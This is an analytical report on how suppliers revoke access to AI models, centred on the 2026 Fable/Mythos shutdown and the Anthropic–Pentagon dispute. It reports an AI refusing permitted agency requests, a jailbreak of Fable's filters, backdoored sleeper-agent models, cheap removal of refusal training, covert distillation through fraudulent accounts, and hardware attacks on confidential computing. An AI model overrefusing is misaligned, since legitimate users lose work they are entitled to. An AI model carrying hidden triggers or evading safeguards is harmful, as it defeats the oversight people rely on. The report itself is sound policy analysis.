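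An authority may also have reason not to revoke a key it knows attackers have. Princeton CITP's *AACS* (2007) describes an attacker who keeps a player's key secret and publishes the title keys of a few films each week. If the authority blacklists the player, the attacker no longer has a reason to keep the key secret and can publish it, which would let people decrypt every disc already sold. The authority may therefore prefer to tolerate the slow release of title keys, and a clever attacker will publish them just slowly enough to avoid being blacklisted.

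AACS could affect old discs through a PC's disc drive, which saved the newest list of revoked programs it had read from any disc and then refused to work with those programs. *WinDVD new keys* (jmac698, 2007), a post on the Doom9 forum, reproduces Corel's notice warning WinDVD users that without the update they would also be unable to play the discs they already owned. This put pressure on honest customers, but attackers got round it by altering the software inside a drive.

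An AI supplier could likewise include a revocation list in an update, but a recipient that suspected this could stop installing updates. Revoking a key under AACS protects only discs released later, so anyone with a leaked key can still read the discs already sold. A supplier that shipped encrypted model weights to many countries could use the same kind of key tree to exclude one country from the next version, but that country could still run the version it already had keys for.

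### Products that check in with a server

Satellite television companies had an easier task. *Was a mistake made in the design of AACS?*, a post on a cryptography mailing list, points out that they lose little by revoking a key. They have a continuing relationship with their subscribers and can send them new hardware. A viewer with an illegal decoder needs a constant supply of new keys to watch new programmes and cannot go back for old ones, whereas a customer who buys a film on disc keeps it permanently.

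In January 2001 the American broadcaster DirecTV used its satellite signal to disable altered smart cards that people were using to watch without paying, about 100,000 of them by estimates at the time. Pirates found ways to revive some of the cards, but DirecTV later issued subscribers a new type that resisted piracy much better.

Software that relies only on a server's permission has a poorer record. Organisations with many copies of Windows can activate them through a server on their own network. Each activation lasts 180 days, so a PC that stops contacting the server eventually loses its activation. But pirates wrote programs that imitate the server, and Windows accepts their responses.

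In March 2010 the games publisher Ubisoft released a PC version of *Assassin's Creed II* that stopped whenever it lost its connection to servers Ubisoft ran itself. Within days, an attack on those servers had locked out some paying customers. Pirates were playing a version that did not need the servers within about two months.

Like the owner of a harvester, Ubisoft's customers already had nearly everything they needed, so pirates only had to remove the check or supply the few missing pieces. An installed AI model that needs its supplier's permission to run would have the same weakness. The supplier could strengthen the check by keeping the model encrypted and sending a key for each session, because removing the check would then leave the file unreadable. The recipient would have to copy the key or the decrypted model during an authorized session. It would need to succeed only once, and a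 state that expected a cut-off would have a strong reason to try early.

### When the recipient state suspends the law

DRM has lasted partly because breaking it is illegal in many countries. The 1996 WIPO Copyright Treaty requires its members to provide legal remedies against people who circumvent such protection. The United States implemented it through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. The studios used the act to sue the hacker magazine 2600 for posting DeCSS, and an appeal court upheld an order against posting the program or linking to it, according to the Berkman Center, a research centre at Harvard. By then hundreds of other sites had offered the program, so the order could not make it secret again. But a company that wanted to sell DVD players in American shops still had to get a licence.

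Intel relied on the same law after losing the HDCP table. Its spokesman told reporters that the technology would remain effective, according to CBS News' *Intel*. He said that using the table would mean building it into a chip, "a difficult and costly thing to do", and that Intel could sue anyone who sold such a device. Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak* said the threat of lawsuits would probably keep the devices off the lawful American market, but noted that countries such as China enforced intellectual-property law less vigorously. A recipient state can remove the legal obstacle altogether and can probably afford to make the chip.

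Russia's own ban on circumvention is in Article 1299 of its Civil Code. After the invasion of Ukraine, the government weakened several kinds of foreign intellectual-property rights, starting with patents. Russian law already let it authorise someone to use a patented invention without the owner's consent, for reasons such as national security. At the end of 2020, it used this power to let a Russian company make the American antiviral drug remdesivir. Owners were entitled to 0.5% of the revenue from such use until Resolution 299 of 6 March 2022 reduced this to zero for owners from "unfriendly" states. Foreign patents remained in force, since each use still needed the government's permission, and the resolution did not apply to the copyright in software.

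Two days later, a new law let the government suspend intellectual-property rules for goods of its choice. The government used it to allow "parallel imports", genuine branded products that traders import without the brand owner's consent. In May, President Putin decreed that Russian companies could pay what they owed many foreign rights holders into special rouble accounts and keep using the licensed work, much as the airlines were doing with their rent.

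In early March 2022 Russia's economy ministry proposed lifting penalties for using unlicensed software from countries that had joined the sanctions, but the law of 8 March left this out. Russian courts also continued to protect some foreign rights. That month a court in Kirov rejected a British company's trademark claim over the cartoon character Peppa Pig because of Britain's sanctions, but an appeal court reversed the decision in June.

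Russia could manage without the software measure. Copies of Windows already installed there kept working after Microsoft suspended new sales in March 2022. Whatever the Civil Code said, if a Russian ministry had removed a licence check from foreign software, the supplier would have had to ask Russian prosecutors to act against their own government.

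## Switching off a hosted model

Old copies of Windows kept running in Russia because they were already installed on computers there. Customers of a hosted AI model have no copy of it, so the supplier can end their use by refusing their requests.

### How a request reaches the model

Using a hosted model takes four steps:

1. The customer opens an account, and the supplier issues a key, a long string of characters that identifies the account.
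2. The customer's software sends a request over the internet, containing the key and a prompt, which is the question or instruction for the model.
3. The supplier's server checks the key and the state of the account. A filter often checks the prompt for signs of misuse as well.
4. If the request passes, the supplier's chips run the model and the server sends back the reply.

To cut a customer off, the supplier changes its records so that the check in step 3 fails, and the next request gets an error message. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the customer never sees the model's weights, design or source code, so engineers in the recipient state have nothing to take apart. As with a Starlink terminal, the customer can't get around the cutoff by staying offline.

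When a supplier switches off a hosted model, the customer's own programs still run, but they get an error instead of an answer. A well-prepared customer can switch them to another company's model, sometimes within minutes, though prompts written for one model may work less well on another. The customer may also lose what it stored with the supplier, such as past conversations or a version of the model adapted to its data.

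### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable was for the general public and had strong filters against such use. Mythos had fewer filters, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer networks.

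Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, found a way past some of Fable's filters. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took their findings to the US Treasury secretary. According to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), about 24 hours of hurried talks followed before the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic.

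His letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its main demand. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence to send either model to any country or to provide it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. This covered some of Anthropic's staff and foreigners living in the United States who were not permanent residents. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

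Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where a user is but is weak evidence of citizenship, and a company in Boston may have Indian and British employees on one account. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) appeared in Fortune at 12:25 the next morning, so the shutdown took at most about seven hours, whereas AerCap had needed seven months to recover one jet from Egypt.

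### What the government feared, and Anthropic's objection

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, gave the fullest version of the government's case, which Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, and the company refused.

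A second possible motive is less certain. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic said nobody had raised this concern with it.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. It essentially consisted of asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws, and the flaws the model found were minor and already known. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese company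 Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But if it is right, the order denied a foreign attacker very little, since Washington could not switch off Kimi. Hoefer calls this an incremental-risk argument, because it depends on what a model adds to the tools an attacker already has. The alternative is to restrict any model with a dangerous ability, even if other models have it. Hoefer thinks this alternative is worth considering, because a government that waits for proof that an ability is new may find that it has already spread.

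Anthropic also objected to the procedure. It agreed that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Some observers suspected retaliation, since the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year after Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Nobody has established that the June order was retaliation.

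### How long the models were off

The government relented in two stages. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of trusted organisations. The letter, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, also covered those organisations' foreign employees. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

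Published accounts disagree about whether Fable came back on 30 June or 1 July. Rasser says it returned on 30 June and that the models were unavailable for 18 days. But on 30 June Anthropic announced that Fable would be available "starting tomorrow", and on 1 July confirmed that access to both models was back. The controls therefore lasted 18 days, but most customers still couldn't use Fable on the nineteenth day. Those who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait a little longer, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

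All of Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, as did its competitors' models. Many customers therefore only had to switch from the best model to the next best, which matters little for drafting letters. Others had built more around Fable. Legion LegalTech, an American company that sells software to lawyers, told a court that losing the model was eroding its viability as a business.

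To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique Amazon had found in more than 99% of cases. An older model, Opus 4.8, answers those requests instead of Fable. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before, and some users complained that Fable was worse after it returned.

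Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to powerful new models to test before release, and to tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks. It promised to set aside computing power for government research and to work on a shared safety standard for the industry.

Anthropic used the classifier to revoke one ability for every user of Fable, while leaving the rest of the model in place and without needing anyone's cooperation. A supplier could do the same to a single customer, for instance by refusing a ministry's requests to write software while still providing translation. But the supplier would have to recognise the unwanted requests, and a determined user can disguise them.

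### Is using a model over a network an export?

Lutnick used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chip technology to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of Lutnick's letter unprecedented. The letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but it applied to foreigners from every country.

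A larger doubt is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Sending the file of weights abroad would clearly be an export. Letting a foreign engineer in California handle the file would probably count too, under a rule on "deemed exports" that treats the release of technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's home country. But ordinary users send prompts and receive text, and never receive the file.

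A Harvard Law Review article argues that remote use of a hosted model is not a "release" of technology under export rules. In 2016 BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, explained that potential access to a technology does not amount to releasing it. The agency has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export controls to remote use. This suggests that the controls do not already apply, although legislators sometimes pass laws to settle a doubt.

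One argument the government could make is that a user who asks a model enough questions can train another model on the replies, so giving access amounts to handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, with much effort, yet the deemed export rule expressly excludes finished programs.

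Rozenshtein suggests that the government could instead apply export law to the model's replies. Export law covers information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks, and a reply might contain such information. The user plainly receives the reply, so there is no doubt that the information has been released. But most replies contain no such information, and Lutnick had restricted the models as a whole. Under this theory, a total ban would make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous replies, which the two sides disputed.

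Legion sued on 23 June, arguing that no law authorized the order. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress had sent Lutnick a dozen questions, reproduced in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), including whether he had followed the public notice process that the law requires before the government restricts an emerging technology. Legion dropped its case once Fable was back, according to its lawyers at Spencer Fane, so no judge has ruled on these issues.

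Under current law, the critics seem to have the better argument about ordinary users. That argument would do little to protect a recipient state, because much of the legal problem came from the order's breadth. The US government can sanction a named country or organisation, and its sanctions on Russia already forbid some cloud services. Sanctions law exempts "informational materials", and a supplier or customer might try to stretch that exemption to cover a model's answers. The legal doubts also didn't delay the June shutdown. Anthropic thought the order was wrong but obeyed it the same evening, as most companies facing criminal penalties would.

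### The court's email, and who decides

The June order was imprecise because it defined its target by nationality. An order against one ministry with a known account would be much easier to carry out. A dispute over a single email account at the International Criminal Court shows how narrow a cut-off can be and how hard it can be to find out who made the decision.

The United States sanctioned the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), Karim Khan, in February 2025 over the court's arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his email, which Microsoft hosted, and had moved to a Swiss provider. When British MPs asked Microsoft about this on 10 February 2026, Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, said it was "the ICC's decision to terminate and respond to that sanction, not Microsoft's" (Business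 and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). When one MP suggested that Microsoft had had to follow the sanction, Milward replied, "We did," and added that the court could switch its own users on and off.

Microsoft later apologised to the committee and asked it to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. Chavez says reporting had indicated that Microsoft warned the court to disconnect Khan or lose its service altogether. Microsoft dropped Milward's version and went back to its standard account, which is that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection and had never stopped or suspended its services to the court.

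That wording leaves unclear who cut him off. If the court disconnected Khan because of a warning, then Microsoft caused the disconnection even though it kept serving the court. A supplier can apparently get a customer to carry out a revocation by threatening a larger one. Khan soon had a new address, since email is easy to replace. The court had more to lose, and by October 2025 it had decided to replace Microsoft's office software with Open Desk, according to the University of Reading's *ICC's Microsoft break is significant break from US tech* (2025).

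A foreign customer keeps its access to a hosted model only while both the provider and the US government are willing. Chavez concludes that the power to cut off customers belongs to the government and not to any provider. This is right about orders like the one in June, when Anthropic wanted to keep serving its customers and could not. But providers also cut off customers without a government order. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the Guardian reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft acted on its own, citing its standard terms, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

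The Israeli case also shows a limit on what a supplier knows about its customers. A supplier could in principle watch for misuse, since every request passes through its servers, and Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days partly for this purpose. But Microsoft had promised its customers privacy and did not look at the ministry's content. It investigated using its own accounts, emails and other business records. The Guardian later reported that the unit had already moved the recordings elsewhere by the time Microsoft acted.

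A customer can also come back under another name, as the Russian army did with Starlink. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but in February 2026 it disclosed that three Chinese AI companies had used Claude through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Just Security, the accounts had exchanged over 16 million prompts and replies with Claude. That is about 670 per account on average, few enough for each account to look like a busy office worker's. A state that asked a model only occasional questions would be even harder to detect.

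### What the customer keeps

Closing an account prevents further use of the model, but the customer keeps what the model has already produced and what they learned from it. A ministry that has used a model to translate an archive still has the translations. Any software the model wrote still runs, and the ministry's own programmers or a different model can maintain it. Anyone who used Fable to find a flaw in a rival's network during the three days before the order still knew about the flaw afterwards.

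The customer may also have used the replies to train a model of its own, which is called distillation. It sends the supplier's model a large number of prompts and saves each one with its reply. It then takes a model whose weights it holds, known as the student, and trains it to give the same replies. In the simplest version, training reduces this quantity:

L(θ) = −(1/n) × sum of log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ), for i = 1 to n

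Here n is the number of saved pairs, xᵢ is a prompt and yᵢ is the supplier's reply to it. The student's weights are θ, and p is the probability that a student with those weights would give that reply. As L falls, the student becomes more likely to answer as the supplier's model did. The formula does not use the supplier's weights, so the customer can train the student without seeing them. Once the customer has collected the replies, it no longer needs the supplier.

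The replies take up little storage space. Models read and write text in tokens, pieces of words that average about four characters in English. Ten billion tokens would take up about 40 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). CyberScoop quotes the agencies' claim that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI.

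China had already rejected a similar accusation from the White House in April, when its embassy in Washington called it "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. In talks in July, however, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026). They have a point, since AI companies everywhere distil their own large models into smaller ones. The American agencies accept that the technique is legitimate, but object to its use on somebody else's model without permission and through disguised accounts.

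Sources also disagree about how much the Chinese companies gained from distillation. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. A distilled model is only a partial copy of its teacher. It learns mostly from the kinds of question its developers thought to ask, and those developers still need chips and a reasonably good model to start with.

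Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that abilities gained through distillation may not last as American companies get better at detecting it, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Better detection would make the next student model harder to train. Suppliers can limit each account's queries, look for groups of accounts that behave alike, and show users only a summary of a model's reasoning. But an existing student does not get worse when its maker loses access to the teacher. A recipient state that expects a cut-off therefore has good reason to start saving replies while its account is still open.

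## Weights in the recipient's hands

When a customer runs a model on its own network, the supplier never receives the requests, so it cannot cut off access by refusing them. Armies and intelligence agencies often insist on this arrangement. The best-documented case is Claude on American military networks. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 reached two courts, and both had to consider what the company could still do to a model it had delivered. Because the recipient was the supplier's own government, it had ways of keeping the model that a foreign government would lack.

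### What Anthropic could do to a delivered model

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national-security work supplied through other companies' platforms. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February 2026 to drop those too. When it refused, he declared it a supply chain risk, a label that keeps a company out of sensitive defence work.

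Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, justified the decision in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He wrote that the company could "attempt to disable" Claude or change how it behaved "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". In a court declaration two weeks later, he called it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would do something like this. If he was right, Anthropic could shut off software on the military's own systems.

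Judge Rita Lin found no evidence of one. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), dated 27 August, she treated the following facts as undisputed:

- Anthropic's part in a deployment ends when it provides the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. After that, the company cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it.
- Anthropic cannot see what the military asks Claude. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores requests for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.
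- A deployed model does not change by itself. To alter it, Anthropic has to train a new model and deliver it as a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they approve it.
- The usage policy is a "purely contractual limit", and Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it.

Most of this comes from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business. The company had an interest in looking powerless, since it was fighting an accusation that it might sabotage the military. But the Pentagon had the installed model, engineers to examine it and a strong reason to prove Ramasamy wrong, and it offered nothing to contradict him. The finding covers only Anthropic, and a cloud company that runs the servers could presumably still switch them off.

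### From a shutdown to a poisoned update

The government soon changed its argument. In his second declaration, a week after the first, Michael left out the shutdown and discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. Government lawyers later told Lin that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". They said Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update, and that its hostile remarks to the press showed the Pentagon could not trust it. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other company's model.

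Poisoning a model is technically possible. In *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic researchers Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. A supplier could in principle use the same method to hide a kill switch in the weights that would make the model useless after a certain date.

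A date-based trigger would be unreliable. A model on an isolated network gets the date only from its operators, who could give it a false one. The supplier would also have to plant the trigger while it was still on good terms with the customer, and if anyone found it, the supplier's other customers would start checking their own models for triggers. Lin saw no reason to believe Anthropic had planned anything like this. The company's clashes with the Pentagon had been open, and before they became public, the Pentagon had cleared it for top-secret work after 18 months of checks.

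Anthropic openly trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix this.

Trained refusals are part of the weights, so they are copied with the file and work without a network connection. But the supplier has to choose them before delivery and cannot tighten them afterwards. A recipient that can read and modify the weights can also remove them with further training. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish did this in 2023 to the largest chat model in Meta's Llama 2 family, for less than $200.

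The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, argues more broadly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor able to withhold, alter or set conditions on an important technology creates a risk even if it has no wish to sabotage anything. This is a sensible reason for an army not to depend on a hosted model in battle. It applies less well to the copies of Claude that the Pentagon already had, because Anthropic could withhold only the next version.

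### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had invoked two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in two courts. The law in Lin's case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. She ruled that Anthropic did not fit that definition, and that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism.

The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, refers to "any person" instead of an adversary. Only the federal appeals court in Washington can review decisions under it. In April that court asked the parties whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them, according to the law firm Jones Walker. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", Bloomberg Government reported in *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk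 Label*.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas pointed to the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude, which had stopped it from doing things government users asked for. He also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation abroad, which had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform. Neither reason depends on Anthropic having access to a deployed model.

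The judges disagreed mainly about the word "manipulate" in the law's definition of a supply chain risk. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in court, explains that the majority took the word to mean skilfully operating or controlling something, whatever the motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at deliberate subversion by deception. She wrote that it did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Under the majority's reading, an American supplier can count as a supply chain risk for openly holding the Pentagon to its licence terms.

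According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected them to agree, because the full court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Lin's order was still in effect after the September ruling. The government had appealed against her earlier, temporary order, but both sides had asked to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled. At the start of December 2026, therefore, only the designation under the 2018 law stood.

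### How the Pentagon tried to keep the service

Anthropic never tried to take Claude away from the military. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and the company accepted in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that the Pentagon could choose its contractors. The government still took steps to ensure it could keep using the model on its own terms.

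At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. He said it could compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the two restrictions. Lin remarked that this would have meant treating the company as essential to national security, days before Hegseth declared it a threat.

Three days later, Hegseth announced that Anthropic would continue its services for up to six months while the Pentagon found a replacement. President Trump told the company to be helpful during that time or face "major civil and criminal consequences". The Pentagon was still seeking a deal. On 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic a hostile party in his memo, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

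According to Lin's findings, the installed copies of Claude would have kept running without Anthropic's help. The six-month order probably mattered more for support, any use of Claude through hosted services, and the legal right to use the model.

Few recipient states could give an American AI company orders like these, but some could pressure its local subsidiary, its employees in the country or the cloud company that runs its servers there. If the US government had ordered a cut-off, the AI company would have to disobey one of the two governments, and its local staff would live under the one that wanted to keep the model.

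### Open-weight models and their licences

The Pentagon's copies of Claude were at least in known places, under signed contracts. The developer of an open-weight model usually doesn't know who has the model, so it has to find a user before it can end their licence.

Licences differ in whether they let the developer withdraw permission to use a model. Meta's licence for Llama 2 lets the company terminate the agreement with anyone who breaks the terms, who must then "delete and cease use of" the model. The model's acceptable-use policy bans military use. Many other developers choose the Apache licence, under which the permission to copy and use the work is "irrevocable". If a foreign army runs a model under that licence, the developer may have no legal right to object. Lawyers also disagree about whether anyone owns the copyright in a model's weights, since a computer produced them.

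Like other licences, a model licence is most effectively terminated when the user is a business that a court can reach. Websites that host downloads will also usually remove a file if its owner has a good claim. Meta's Llama 4 licence does not grant companies based in the EU the right to use its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. A European bank would be unwise to ignore that restriction.

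A developer has little time to withdraw a model after publishing its weights. In April 2024 a team of Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and withdrew it within about a day because they had forgotten to test it for toxic output. Other people had already downloaded the weights, and they posted copies. Microsoft had released some of the models under the Apache licence, so people who kept those were probably within their rights.

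The best-known military case involves Meta's Llama. In November 2024 Reuters reported on a paper published that June by six Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. They had adapted an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) into ChatBIT, a tool for answering questions on military subjects. They trained it further on only about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta said that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised, and called a single outdated version of Llama irrelevant given how much China was spending on AI.

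Meta was right that the army had broken its terms, but it could do very little about it. Under Llama 2's licence, disputes go to the courts of California, where a Chinese military institute has no need to appear. There is also no sign that the complaint changed Chinese practice. In June 2025 the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future judged that the Chinese military and its suppliers had adapted a range of language models for intelligence work, including Meta's. By then they also had good Chinese models to choose from, so losing Llama altogether would have harmed the army little. Reuters found a dozen Chinese military tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek.

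### Encrypted weights and a key on loan

A supplier that wants to install a model and still be able to revoke it has one serious technical option. It can ship the weights encrypted and lend the recipient's machine the key. This relies on confidential computing, in which a processor runs a program in a protected area that the machine's own operator cannot read. The details vary, but a full scheme would work roughly like this:

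1. The supplier encrypts the weights with a secret key and delivers the encrypted file.
2. The recipient's server starts in its protected mode. As it does so, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the software it is loading, which would change if anyone altered that software.
3. The protected software creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The processor then signs a statement that contains the fingerprint, the temporary public key and a random number that the supplier has just sent. This signed statement is called remote attestation.
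4. The supplier checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip, that the fingerprint matches software it has approved, and that the random number is the new one, so that nobody can reuse an old statement.
5. If all is well, the supplier encrypts the secret key with the temporary public key and sends it, together with an expiry time. Only the protected software has the private key needed to read it.
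6. The protected software decrypts the weights and starts answering questions. When the time runs out, it erases the key and the weights unless the supplier has renewed the loan.

The supplier revokes the model by not renewing its authorization. It does not have to send a command, so the recipient gains nothing by disconnecting the machine. The stolen harvesters, by contrast, kept working unless a command reached them.

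Shorter loans make revocation faster. If each loan lasts L days and the supplier decides at a random moment to stop renewing it, the model will run for another L/2 days on average, and L days at most. The average is about two weeks for a 30-day loan and 12 hours for a one-day loan. But with a one-day loan, an honest customer would also lose its model whenever the connection or the supplier's key server failed for more than a day. A hospital would want the longer loan, and so would an air-gapped ministry, whose staff would have to carry the statement out and the supplier's reply back in on a memory stick.

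The expiry time also needs a clock that the recipient cannot change. The operator of a server can normally set its clock to any date, so the protected software has to get the time from another source. The supplier could instead limit each loan to a fixed number of answers.

### What exists already, and how fast it runs

Most of the parts for such a scheme can already be bought. Intel and AMD make server processors with protected modes, and Nvidia added one to its H100 AI chip. Google offers its Gemini models for customers' own data centres. They run on Nvidia machines whose confidential computing is meant to hide the customer's data from Google and the model from the customer. In June 2025 Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a design for keeping weights and customers' data encrypted whenever they are outside protected hardware.

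*Fortify Your Foundations* (Chrapek, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2024) describes a proof of concept that a team from ETH Zurich and Intel built on an Intel server processor. The team ran two Llama 2 models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, entirely inside the processor's protected modes. The models lost less than 10% of the speed they had on the same kind of machine without protection. The team was trying to prevent theft, so an expiring key would have to be added. Adding one is fairly simple, because it mostly involves the server that hands out keys.

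Large models need AI chips, where the slowdown is also small. In a 2025 study, Chrapek and colleagues measured a 4–8% drop in the number of words an H100 could process. Most of the delay comes from encrypting data as it moves between the main processor and the AI chip. The weights are transferred once, when the model loads, and afterwards only short pieces of text go back and forth. Bigger models tend to slow down less because they do more calculation for each piece of text.

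A supplier could accept a few per cent loss of speed in exchange for the power to revoke a model. No supplier is publicly known to have used this method to cut off a government, so the evidence on whether it would hold up comes from people who have attacked the hardware.

### A state that owns the machine

Confidential computing was designed to stop hackers and dishonest administrators from reading the data of companies that rent computers in somebody else's data centre. These companies can usually assume that nobody will open the server and attach equipment to it, because the cloud provider guards the building and would ruin its own business by attacking customers. A recipient state that wanted to keep a model would run the servers and guard the building itself, so it could open the servers and attach equipment.

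Academic researchers have repeatedly shown what someone in that position can do. BadRAM and Battering RAM came from teams that included researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham. WireTap came from groups at Georgia Tech and Purdue University in the United States, which also took part in TEE.fail. All four attacks target the connection between a processor and its separate memory modules, where data travels in encrypted form. StackWarp, from the German research centre CISPA, requires only the control over a server's software that any operator has, with no physical tampering.

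| Attack | What the attacker needed | What it exposed | How the makers replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (December 2024) | About $10 of parts and brief access to the memory | Protected memory on AMD servers, and a way to fake attestation | AMD issued a fix |
| Battering RAM (October 2025) | A $50 device inside the server | Protected memory on Intel and AMD servers | Physical attacks are outside the product's promises |
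| WireTap (October 2025) | Under $1,000 of equipment attached to the server | The key with which an Intel processor proves it is genuine | The same |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Under $1,000 of equipment attached to a newer server | Similar keys from newer Intel processors, and secrets from AMD ones | The same |
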